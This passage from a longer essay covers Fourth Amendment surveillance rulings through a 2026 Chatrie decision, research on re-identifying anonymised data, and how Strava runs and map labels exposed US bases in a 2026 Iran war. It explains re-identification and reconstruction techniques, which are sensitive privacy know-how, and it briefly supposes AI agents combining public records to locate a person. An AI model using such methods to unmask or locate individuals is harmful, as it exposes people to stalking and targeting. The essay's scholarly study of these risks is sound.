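In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority adopted that view for mobile phone location records. Police investigating a string of shop robberies had obtained the records from Timothy Carpenter's carriers with a court order that required less than probable cause. The carriers had logged his phone's connections to their masts an average of 101 times a day, and each entry placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search, and it did not question the use of ordinary tools such as security cameras.

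Chief Justice John Roberts considered more than the quantity of data. People carry their phones into places a car can't go, such as homes and doctors' offices. Carriers also keep records on everybody, so police can retrace the movements of someone whom nobody suspected at the time. The government argued that such rough data placed Carpenter at the robberies only by inference. Roberts replied that police could combine the records with other information to deduce a detailed log of Carpenter's movements, and that this could be a search even though it required an inference. Otherwise, police could avoid the Fourth Amendment by collecting only data that reveals little until someone combines it.

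The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, built on this in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). During 2020, a contractor's aeroplanes had photographed about 90 per cent of Baltimore once a second for up to twelve hours a day. Each person appeared as a blurred dot, and every track broke off in the evening because the planes did not fly at night. The court held, by eight votes to seven, that accessing this data was a search. Police could follow a dot from a shooting to a house, then identify the person using auxiliary information from street cameras, plate readers and other records.

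### What goes into the total?

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, had argued against this approach in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Judges had traditionally asked whether each individual act by an officer was a search. Kerr warned that if they judged an investigation as a whole instead, they would face a series of questions that the theory gave them no way to answer.

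He asked how long police may watch someone before it becomes a search. *Maynard* dealt with 28 days and *Carpenter* later dealt with seven, but an officer on the third day of tracking needs to know whether three days is too long. He also asked which tools count. A GPS tracker might, but so might a camera on a pole outside a house or a detective in a parked car. If police use each for three days, it is unclear whether that counts as nine days of watching.

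Judges must also decide which acts to group together. If police track a car for two days, stop for a month and start again, that could count as one period of surveillance or two. A city force and the FBI may each stay under the limit but exceed it together. And if a computer stores thousands of sightings that nobody reads, it is unclear whether the search happens when a camera takes the pictures or when an analyst puts them together. Kerr preferred that judges keep evaluating each step separately. If a new tool gave police too much power, judges could bring its use under the Fourth Amendment, or legislators could regulate it.

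Vagueness alone is a weak objection to the mosaic theory, since probable cause is a vague standard too. But a magistrate applies probable cause before the search begins. Under the mosaic theory, an officer has to notice when lawful watching becomes a search, and a judge may decide years later that this happened on the fifth day. Duration is also a poor measure for an AI agent, which may need only ten minutes to combine ten years of posts. The grouping problem seems the hardest of the three, because the idea that the whole reveals more than its parts doesn't imply an answer to it.

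### 176 cameras in Norfolk

Kerr's questions all came up in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a U.S. District Court case. Police in Norfolk, Virginia, use 176 cameras from the company Flock Safety, which photograph passing cars and store the licence plate, time and place in a database that officers can search without a warrant. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, neither of them suspected of a crime, sued the city and its police chief. By the plaintiffs' count, between mid-February and early July 2025 the cameras recorded Schmidt's car 526 times, or about four times a day, and Arrington's 849 times, or about six times a day.

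The judge, Mark Davis, heard argument on 14 January 2026 and ruled for the city later that month. The federal government had filed a statement supporting the city. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* summarizes the ruling as finding that the cameras did not capture the whole of anyone's movements, the deciding phrase in *Carpenter*. Plate readers show a car at one junction and then, perhaps an hour later, at another, but not the route, any stop in between or who was driving. Davis accepted that a network of plate readers could one day become intrusive enough to need a warrant, but found that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

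The ruling makes Kerr's first question concrete but doesn't answer it. Nobody in Norfolk can tell from it whether the result would change at 300 cameras or at 3,000. The answer also depends on what one counts. Virginia law generally makes police delete plate records after 21 days, so at the rates above, an officer who looked up the two cars on an ordinary day would have found about 80 records for Schmidt and 130 for Arrington. Those records would be far less detailed than Baltimore's second-by-second tracks, but they could easily show when Arrington leaves for work and which evenings she doesn't come straight home. Baltimore's tracks had gaps every night, and the Fourth Circuit still found a search because police could fill the gaps with other information.

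City officials welcomed the ruling, according to Courthouse News' *Judge holds Norfolk's license plate reader use constitutional*, and the plaintiffs said they would appeal. Their lawyers at the Institute for Justice, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* in the Fourth Circuit on 13 April. A week later, several organizations filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes one from civil liberties groups, which objects that the plate readers collect location points on people who aren't suspected of anything and aggregate them in sprawling, connected databases. EPIC (2026) argued that police can combine the plate data with other data to infer who people are. That argument would raise Kerr's second question, about adding up different tools.

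The appeal was apparently still undecided in late November, but it had already revealed how officers used the database. Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026), relaying The Virginian-Pilot, reports that the reasons officers logged for their searches included a stolen pet and "protestor identification". The second reason suggests that even a single sighting could do harm, since a photograph of a car near a demonstration may be all an officer wants.

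### Two hours around a bank robbery

While the Norfolk appeal was under way, the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about much less data. On 20 May 2019, an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a church next door while apparently talking on a phone. Police learned nothing more, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which starts from a place and time instead of a suspect and orders a company to hand over data on every phone that was there.

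The company was Google, which offered a service called Location History. If a user switched it on, the service logged the phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the credit union and set out three steps.

1. Google supplied data without names for all phones inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
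2. Police picked nine of them, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, now including places outside the circle.
3. Police picked three of the nine, and Google supplied their names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added in a concurring opinion that officers had first asked for the further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The tracks of three of the nine led to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital, so the procedure also gave police some private details about people who had merely been near a bank.

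The trial court thought the warrant was unconstitutional but refused Chatrie's request to suppress the data, because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit then held that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The full court reheard the case and split seven to seven on that point.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, but on the ground that the data were Chatrie's own property, much like a diary. He would drop the test of reasonable expectations. He asked why following Chatrie electronically for an hour or two should invade his privacy when a detective could have tailed him for as long without a warrant.

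Kagan first compared Location History with the phone carriers' records in Carpenter. Location History was far more precise and recorded about 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in the carriers' records. Users also consulted it as a kind of journal. The government barely contested these points. It argued mainly that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone's life, and asked for what Kagan called a "grace period" before the Fourth Amendment applies.

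She gave several reasons for refusing. Even a two-hour record can be very private, depending on which hours it covers, as Sotomayor's examples in *Jones* had shown. Police can also start from a place, drawing the circle around a clinic, a gun show or a political rally to see who was there. The Amendment has never required an intrusion to go "too far" to count as a search. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. An officer also can't know beforehand what the data will reveal, so whether something is a search can't depend on what it finds.

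She also wrote that a time limit protects people less than it seems to, because police choose the two hours in hindsight from a record that covers every hour. The majority was worried about the government's access to the whole database, which Kagan compared to a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any moment.

A threshold would also have been hard to apply. Kagan asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether federal and state investigators would get six hours each. Kerr had raised similar problems in 2012. The Supreme Court avoided them by setting the threshold for this kind of data at zero. Kerr had supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026). According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring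 Warrant for Google Location Data*, he found the opinion "surprising" and thought it might give people more privacy on their phones than in their homes.

The government also argued that Chatrie had given the data to Google. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a business, such as bank records or dialled numbers. The majority refused to apply the doctrine, as the Court had for phone location records in *Carpenter*, even though users had to switch Location History on. Google repeatedly prompted users to do so, without explaining in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. Whether the government needs a warrant for location data that it buys is a separate dispute.

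The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether Chatrie's warrant was valid. The Fourth Circuit may again find that the officers acted in good faith, so the ruling may not help him. Google has meanwhile moved Location History from its servers to users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

### The dissent

Alito thought the Court should not have taken the case, because its decision would probably change nothing for Chatrie and concerned a procedure Google had already made obsolete. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only this part of his opinion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of the rest, and wrote that she did not dispute *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

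On the merits, Alito's position was consistent with his opinion in *Jones* fourteen years earlier. He had been sure then that four weeks of tracking was long enough to count as a search, and he was equally sure that two hours was too short. In his view, *Carpenter* rested on a comprehensive record of someone's life that the person could hardly avoid creating, whereas Chatrie's record was brief, centred on a public place and came from an optional service. If it included a private home, a judge could suppress that part.

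He admitted that a rule based on duration draws awkward lines, but replied that the majority had drawn one too. Bank and card records can show which clinics someone visits and which churches they donate to, yet police don't need a warrant for them. He also wondered about purchase histories, search histories and payment apps, and observed that a single company may hold several of these and has reasons to combine them. This is probably his best point. If the danger is what a database reveals about a person's life, it is hard to see why location records get full protection while payment records get none.

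### What remains of the mosaic theory

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may be the practical end of the mosaic theory of searches. If obtaining two hours of location data is a search, courts no longer have to ask how many days of data make a mosaic. TeachPrivacy also reads the decision broadly, as meaning that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even in public. But the decision can also be read more narrowly, as protecting one kind of data and leaving open whether combining observations made in public is a search. The Court announced no new test for searches. It used the expectation-of-privacy framework from *Katz*, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes.

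For phone location data, the first reading is largely right. If a single observation is already a search, nobody needs to show that many of them add up to one. But Kagan's statement that quantity doesn't matter applies only where the Fourth Amendment already protects the information. The mosaic theory was meant for cases where no single observation is protected and a defendant argues that all of them together should be. Kagan did not overrule *Knotts*. She distinguished it partly because the beeper was crude technology and partly because it followed a car only on public roads, whereas phones go indoors.

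Plate readers fall between the two cases because they are sophisticated but monitor only the road. Trial judges have since disagreed about them. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, describes an Oklahoma case from October in which a deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The query returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. Judge Sara Hill suppressed the evidence from the search and called the practice indiscriminate mass surveillance. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive. He relied on the old rule that a driver on a public road has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the car's movements.

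Hill's fifty sightings in a month are fewer than the 80 or so that a query on Schmidt's car would have returned for three weeks, though hers covered several states and his covered one city. So either the number of sightings isn't the deciding factor, or judges are treating it inconsistently. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that the recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. According to the headline of Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), such challenges are unlikely to succeed. Until an appeals court rules, this more cautious view looks better supported, since *Knotts* still governs public roads.

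The majority's remark about choosing two hours from a complete record may help the Norfolk plaintiffs, because it shifts attention from the data police took to the data they could have taken. A judge following that approach would focus less on the number of photographs of Schmidt and more on how much the camera database can reveal about anyone in the city. The mosaic theory would survive in a different form, with judges assessing how much a whole system can reveal instead of adding up observations of one person. Davis partly took this approach in his ruling, and he found the database too patchy.

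Even this would not settle cases where there is no such database. Suppose a detective asks an AI agent to find out where someone spends her evenings, and it combines race results, restaurant reviews, a friend's photographs and a few license plate records. *Knotts* covers the plate records and the rest is on public websites, so no single source obviously requires a warrant. The revealing record doesn't exist until the agent answers. Roberts's point about inference in *Carpenter* and the identification of dots in *Beautiful Struggle* would help her argue that this was a search. But in both cases, as in *Chatrie*, police started from one large collection of tracking data.

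These arguments apply only to governments. The Fourth Amendment binds federal, state and local officials, and it can reach a private company that acts as their instrument, as Gorsuch noted when he described Google searching its records on police orders. It doesn't restrict a stalker, a burglar, an employer or a journalist who uses an AI agent for their own purposes. If a detective and a woman's jealous former partner both ask an agent for her address, only the detective can violate the Amendment. The former partner may break a law against stalking or unauthorized access to a computer, but those laws generally depend on what he does to her or to someone's computer, and he may not have done anything to either when the agent gives him her address.

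## Naming people in records without names: what privacy research has measured

Organizations often delete names from records before sharing them, believing this makes the records harmless. In the first step of the *Chatrie* warrant, for example, Google gave police the movements of 19 phones without the users' names. Re-identification means putting a name back on such a record. Usually the record still contains a few ordinary facts, another source lists the same facts with a name, and only one person fits both. Researchers have been measuring how many facts this takes since the 1990s.

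### Twenty-eight bits

If a fraction p of the population shares a fact, learning that fact about someone gives −log₂(p) bits. Singling out one of about 340 million US residents takes log₂(340,000,000), or about 28.3 bits. Sex, date of birth and ZIP code, which people routinely write on forms, come to more than that:

| Fact | Fits about | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 person in 2 | 1.0 |
| Day and month of birth | 1 in 365 | 8.5 |
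| Year of birth | 1 in 78 | 6.3 |
| A ZIP code with 25,000 residents | 1 in 13,600 | 13.7 |
| Total | 1 in 774 million | 29.5 |

On slightly different assumptions, John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* arrives at 29.7 bits. It is tempting to conclude that these facts identify everybody, but some combinations belong to several people and others to nobody. The 25,000 people in that ZIP code share 2 × 365 × 78 = 56,940 possible combinations of sex and birth date. If birth dates fall at random, the chance that a given resident has a combination to herself is:

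(1 − 1/56,940)²⁴⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.64

A calculation on John D. Cook's site gives the same answer. Making 99 per cent of Americans unique by chance would take about 35 bits.

Adding up the bits is correct only if the facts are independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the odds on another. Age and address are not independent. In 1990, people aged 19 to 24 made up about 9 per cent of the US population, so learning that someone was in this age group gave 3.5 bits. In ZIP code 11794, a university campus at Stony Brook, New York, the same age group made up 86 per cent of residents, so learning this gave only 0.2 bits to anyone who already knew the ZIP code.

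The sum can also be too low. ZIP code 60602 in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than twelve residents under 65. Knowing that someone there was forty was almost enough to identify them, even without a birthday. Both ZIP codes appear in Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the study that made these three facts famous.

### How many Americans are unique?

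Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It contained the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many US states collected hospital records that listed ZIP code, birth date and sex beside each patient's diagnosis, and some sold copies without the names. Anyone with both lists could match them on those three facts. A match would identify a patient if only one person had that combination, and Sweeney estimated that this was probably true of 87 per cent of Americans, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census.

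The census tables didn't include birth dates, so she estimated uniqueness from the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date, which is 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 for people aged 19 to 24. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted them all as likely to be unique. If it had more, she counted none of them.

This rule overcounts unique people. Sweeney justified it with the pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that some people share a combination when people outnumber combinations, but not that everyone is unique when they don't. If 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 per cent of them are unique. The rule sometimes undercounts too. Stony Brook had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24, more than the number of combinations, so Sweeney counted none of them as unique, though about a third probably were.

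Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, re-estimated the share of Americans who are uniquely identified by ZIP code, sex and date of birth, and got 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. He took the number of people of each sex and age in 33,233 ZIP code areas and assumed that births were spread evenly over the year. If n people share a ZIP code, sex and year of birth, the chance that a given person shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For Americans under 50, the median n was about 200, which gives a 58 per cent chance of being unique.

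Golle couldn't explain the gap between his result and Sweeney's because he lacked the details of her method. He suspected that the 1990 data on ages within ZIP codes were too coarse. Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of the gap. Golle's figure is the better one to quote, and it is close to the rough calculation above.

He found that leaving out part of the birth date makes far fewer people unique. With only the month and year of birth, 4.2 per cent of people were unique, and with only the year, 0.2 per cent. Replacing the ZIP code with a county, while keeping the full birth date, reduced the share to 14.8 per cent, but 43.6 per cent of people were still in a group of five or fewer. Picking out one person from such a group takes at most another 2.3 bits of information, which a job or a first name could easily supply.

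Naming the person in a unique record requires matching it to a source that includes names. Sweeney later tested this on volunteers who had put their DNA data online without their names. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, she named 241 of them, or 42 per cent, well below the 63 per cent who would be unique by Golle's estimate. The project that held the data confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, allowing for nicknames.

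### Film ratings

One common defence, called k-anonymity, was to blur the identifying columns of a table, for instance by replacing birth dates with birth years, until at least k people shared each combination of values. The publisher had to decide in advance which columns an outsider might already know.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed why that decision can be impossible. In 2006, the film rental company Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told contestants that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find them in the release, because it was only a sample and Netflix had altered some of the data. A single rating doesn't identify a subscriber well, because hundreds of people or more have usually given the same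 one, but hardly any two subscribers have rated nearly the same set of films.

Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote a program that compares a few known ratings and their dates with every record. It gives more weight to obscure films, because fewer people have seen them. It reports a match only if the best record scores at least 1.5 standard deviations above the runner-up. To test how much an attacker needs to know, they took a few ratings from a subscriber's record, added errors and checked whether the result still singled out that record. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates that could be off by two weeks, singled out 99 per cent of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days singled out 68 per cent. For the other 32 per cent, an attacker with those two ratings lacked only about three of the roughly 19 bits of information needed to pick one subscriber out of 480,189.

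Narayanan and Shmatikov also compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) with the Netflix records and found two strong matches. In one, the best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the next. From that record they guessed at the user's politics and religious views, using films he had not rated publicly. Nobody confirmed the matches, though a lead that large is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They acknowledged that two matches do not show what share of IMDb users an attacker could identify.

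Their program still needed a list of films and dates, whereas language models can match pseudonymous authors to their real names from ordinary writing.

### Four places and times

Movements are about as distinctive as film ratings. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of records showing which antennas 1.5 million mobile phone users had connected to, hour by hour. Four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 per cent of people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with roughly the tenth root of the resolution. By that formula, data ten times coarser would keep about 79 per cent of the original uniqueness.

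Other researchers objected that people would be harder to tell apart in a larger dataset. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1 per cent of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on the records of a million people. The method predicted that two points would identify 30 per cent of them, but the actual share was about 70 per cent. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one other person with an identical record, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

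Farzanehfar and colleagues estimated that four points would single out 93 per cent of a population of 60 million. They used a statistical model because they had no dataset of that size. They also derived a minimum that depends on fewer assumptions, which is 22 per cent for four points and 87 per cent for five. The objection therefore has some merit for four points but very little for five.

The rate also depends on how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen, China, and that further points raised this only to about 80 per cent. Many users there made few calls, so their records held few points to match.

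Researchers took the known points from the records themselves, as they did for most of the Netflix results. Farzanehfar and colleagues credit Narayanan and Shmatikov with showing that close to 90 per cent of people in the Netflix data could be re-identified, but that figure comes from a simulation, and only the two IMDb users were re-identified outside it. A real searcher has to get the four points from somewhere else. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (2024) describes how this happened with New York taxi records, through photographs that whoever released the data could not control. Paparazzi photographs of celebrities often showed a cab's identification number, so anyone who matched them to the records could follow the celebrity's trip.

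### Reconstructing records from totals

Published totals can reveal facts about individuals, even though they look much safer than individual records. Suppose a company reports 40 employees with diabetes in March and 41 in April. If only one person joined in between, nobody left, and nobody else's health changed, the two totals reveal that the newcomer has diabetes. An obvious remedy is to make each total slightly wrong.

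In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding small errors to answers doesn't protect privacy if the publisher answers too many questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. For example, an attacker might know everything in a database of 100 patients except who has diabetes. The attacker can ask how many patients in any group have it, and each answer may be wrong by up to five. The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of diabetics that would give counts within five of all the answers. At least one exists, because the true list fits.

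Any list that fits must be right about at least 80 patients. Suppose a list left out eleven diabetics. One of the questions was about exactly those eleven people, and since the true count is eleven, the answer was at least six. The list implies a count of zero, which is more than five below that answer, so the attacker would have rejected it. The same argument rules out a list that wrongly includes eleven healthy patients. A surviving list can therefore contain at most ten mistakes of each kind.

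This attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ questions, far more than anyone could ask. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version that needs only about as many random questions as there are people. It works only if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which for 10,000 patients means well below 100, or 1 per cent of the total. Statisticians accept errors of about that size whenever they work from a random sample, so an agency that gave more accurate answers than a good survey could expose its whole database.

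Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook's summary, the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery": "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy". They add that preventing reconstruction doesn't by itself protect people. If an agency deleted half the patients at random and published everything about the rest, nobody could reconstruct the full database, but the fifty remaining patients would have no privacy.

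### The 2010 census

The largest test of this idea used US Census Bureau data. For the 2010 census, the Bureau released individual records for only a 10 per cent sample, without names, and gave locations no more precise than an area of at least 100,000 people. It had looser rules for tables. It swapped some households between places, then published totals for individual census blocks, some of which had a single resident. Altogether it released more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, or nearly 500 per person.

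Such tables can reveal individual records when they are combined. For example, one table might show that a block has a man of 36 and women of 34 and 71, while another lists one Asian man and two White women. The 36-year-old man must be Asian, although neither table links his age to his race. Someone who knows from another source that a particular man of that age lives there can then learn how he answered the race question.

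In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of them current or former Census Bureau employees, used 34 of the published tables to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each person in the country. With ages sorted into 38 groups, an outsider could prove from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was correct in 70 per cent of blocks, home to 97 million people. "Correct" means that a record matched the Bureau's file after the swapping, so it could still be wrong about a real household.

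Critics had attacked an earlier version of this research, in which the Bureau claimed it could re-identify 179 million people. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives the records different identities. For example, if the small block had two men, aged 36 and 50, one Asian and one White, the tables wouldn't show which man was Asian. This is a good objection to the claim about 179 million people, but it doesn't apply to the blocks where Abowd and colleagues could prove their reconstruction correct, which contain just under a third of the population.

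Other critics, including Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, argued that the method was no better than guessing, which can be quite accurate. If 49 of a block's 50 residents are White, guessing "White" for everyone will be right 98 per cent of the time. In a large block, an invented record of a 36-year-old woman will often match a real resident by chance.

Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common answer on their block, for whom guessing the majority is always wrong. For 3.4 million such people, in blocks the researchers had reconstructed perfectly, an attacker could infer the right answer with 95 per cent accuracy. They make up only about 1 per cent of the population, so the critics were also partly right about the earlier headline number. But they have the most reason to worry, since they are the people a neighbour or an official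 would be trying to find when looking for minority households.

### Differential privacy

The work on reconstruction led researchers to define differential privacy, which limits how much published results can depend on any one person's data. Let M be a procedure that produces statistics from a database and adds some randomness. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

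Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one patient's record from "diabetes" to "no diabetes" makes any published result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. Someone who thought the patient had a 50 per cent chance of having diabetes could raise that estimate to at most 52.5 per cent after seeing the result. Differential privacy was designed to protect against readers with outside knowledge, like the neighbour who already knew Ben's shift, and this limit holds even for someone who already knows everything about everyone else in the database.

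An agency can achieve ε = 0.1 for a simple count by adding random noise, typically about ten in either direction. That noise hardly affects the count for a county with 8,000 diabetics, but it makes the count for a block of thirty people almost useless.

The guarantee weakens with every release. If an agency makes k releases about the same people, each with its own ε, the values add up:

ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

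Twenty releases at 0.1 each allow a total of 2, and e² is about 7.4. Someone who started from even odds could reach 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. If all twenty releases answer the same question with fresh noise, they reveal more together because a reader can average them. Each answer is off by about ten, but the average of twenty is typically off by only two or three. Adding the values gives the worst case, and releases on unrelated topics will usually reveal less. An agency can set a total in advance, often called a privacy budget, and stop publishing when the total is reached.

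The Census Bureau adopted this framework for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues report that it defeats their attack, and that the alternatives they tested either left people exposed or damaged the data too much for redrawing voting districts. Several of them worked for the bureau, so they were not neutral judges of the system.

In 2026 the Trump administration issued an order banning the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using statistical noise to protect privacy, according to Wang's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). By the fundamental law, an agency that wants to protect privacy can make its answers less accurate or give fewer of them. Without noise, it has to rely mainly on publishing less. Census officials have conceded that the rule will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau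 Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that health policy researchers could lose data they depend on.

### Nobody keeps the total for the open web

A privacy budget works because the agency holds all the original data, adds the noise itself and knows what it has already published. This is harder with even two data holders. Two hospitals that treat the same patient may each keep to a privacy-loss limit of 1, but together they allow a loss of 2, and neither knows about the other's releases. Their losses can still be added up, but somebody would have to collect the figures and have the power to refuse the next release. The same problem arises when several AI agents answer questions about the same private data and none of them sees the others'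 answers.

Most of what an AI agent finds on the web contains no numbers to collect. In the case of the student with the anonymous account, the conference's list of papers is exact. An exact fact about a person has no finite ε, because changing that person's record would change the result with certainty. Replacing some authors with people who hadn't written the papers would add noise, but it would also make the list useless. The student's post about campus food and the city beside it are exact too, and she published both herself.

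Differential privacy also doesn't prevent conclusions about a person that someone could draw without that person's record. A reader could guess that the writer who complained about a hook turn lives in Melbourne even if no database had ever included her, because the clue depends on a general fact about the city's traffic.

Anna could try to keep her own budget and stop posting once strangers could work out her shifts. She would have to count everything that Ben, her employer and her friends post about her, and a friend might post something new the day after she stopped.

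## Running apps, map labels and phone data: the exposure of US bases in the 2026 Iran war

In late 2017 Strava, the company behind a popular exercise-tracking app, published a world map that combined the routes its users had run and cycled, without naming anyone. North America and Europe had too many routes to reveal much, but in war zones hardly anyone except soldiers and aid workers wore an expensive fitness tracker. Fortune (2018) reports that Nathan Ruser, an Australian conflict analyst, realized that the activity there marked US military bases. Combining many people's data can hide the individuals, but here the sensitive information was about the group.

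The map also revealed a US base in Niger that the public hadn't known about, and the layouts of several others, because soldiers jogged around their perimeters. Slayton (2026), in *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava*, writes that the Pentagon responded by banning troops and civilian staff from using location features on work or personal devices. The ban dates from August 2018 and applied in operational areas, according to the Chinese press report *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (Red Star News, 2026).

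On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded with missiles and drones against US bases across the Middle East. A ceasefire began in April, and fighting resumed in July. Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026) carries an Associated Press investigation that used satellite images to document more than 115 strikes on 26 sites. Journalists also found that much information about these bases was already on public websites. That alone does not show that the information could have helped Iran choose targets, much less that it did.

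### Runs that ended at a barracks

In August 2026 the British broadcaster Sky News reported that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at military sites in the region covered by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East. Iran later attacked many of those sites, according to Slayton. Mediaite's *Iran Accuses U.S. of Using Human Shields After American Soldiers Relocate* cites a New York Times figure of about 40,000 US troops in the region when the war began. The Strava users therefore amounted to roughly 3 per cent of the force, or less if some were contractors or had served there at different times.

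That was enough to show troops' habits at Muwaffaq Salti, an air base in Jordan. They regularly posted their runs, stopped in March and resumed in April, when the runs were concentrated around barracks. Red Star News, which also relays Sky News's findings, reports that 76 per cent of the runs at the base started or ended at one barracks. On 17 July Iranian missiles hit housing at the base and killed three soldiers. Red Star News says the target was the barracks in the running data, but Slayton writes only that Iran targeted the base's housing.

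One run that ends at a building may mean only that the runner stopped for water, but dozens that start and end there suggest that people sleep in it. The resumption in April may have been the most useful detail, because a satellite picture can show a barracks but not easily whether anyone is sleeping there in a given month. That had become uncertain because US commanders reportedly dispersed their personnel early in the war (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

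Sky News also followed the runs of a Navy contractor in Manama, Bahrain, where the US Fifth Fleet is headquartered. The contractor left the naval base after Iran attacked it in the first hours of the war and then, according to Red Star News, began running laps in the courtyard of a city hotel. Six days later a missile hit the hotel and wounded two Pentagon employees. Laps around a hotel courtyard look like any guest's exercise, and these were revealing only because the same account had earlier logged runs at a naval base.

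A single run can sometimes be enough to reveal a military position. In March a sailor on the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle* gave away the ship's exact location in mid-voyage by posting his runs.

CENTCOM had told troops in December 2025 to turn off location services when they didn't need them, and it imposed its strictest level of restrictions on the day the war began, but people kept posting. Strava told Sky News that it offers privacy controls and expects people in sensitive professions to use them. Those controls can protect an individual's account, but even if a soldier hid every run, other people's runs would still have pointed to the barracks where that soldier slept.

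### Map labels and gym reviews

People can also expose a base's buildings by labelling them on online maps. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, studied four heavily attacked bases for the investigative group Bellingcat: Camp Buehring and Camp Arifjan in Kuwait, Muwaffaq Salti, and Al Udeid in Qatar. Google Maps and other services carried dozens of labels for headquarters, accommodation, gyms and fuel points. This is crowdsourced observation, in which many people each add a small record to a shared collection, usually for an ordinary reason such as helping newcomers find the gym.

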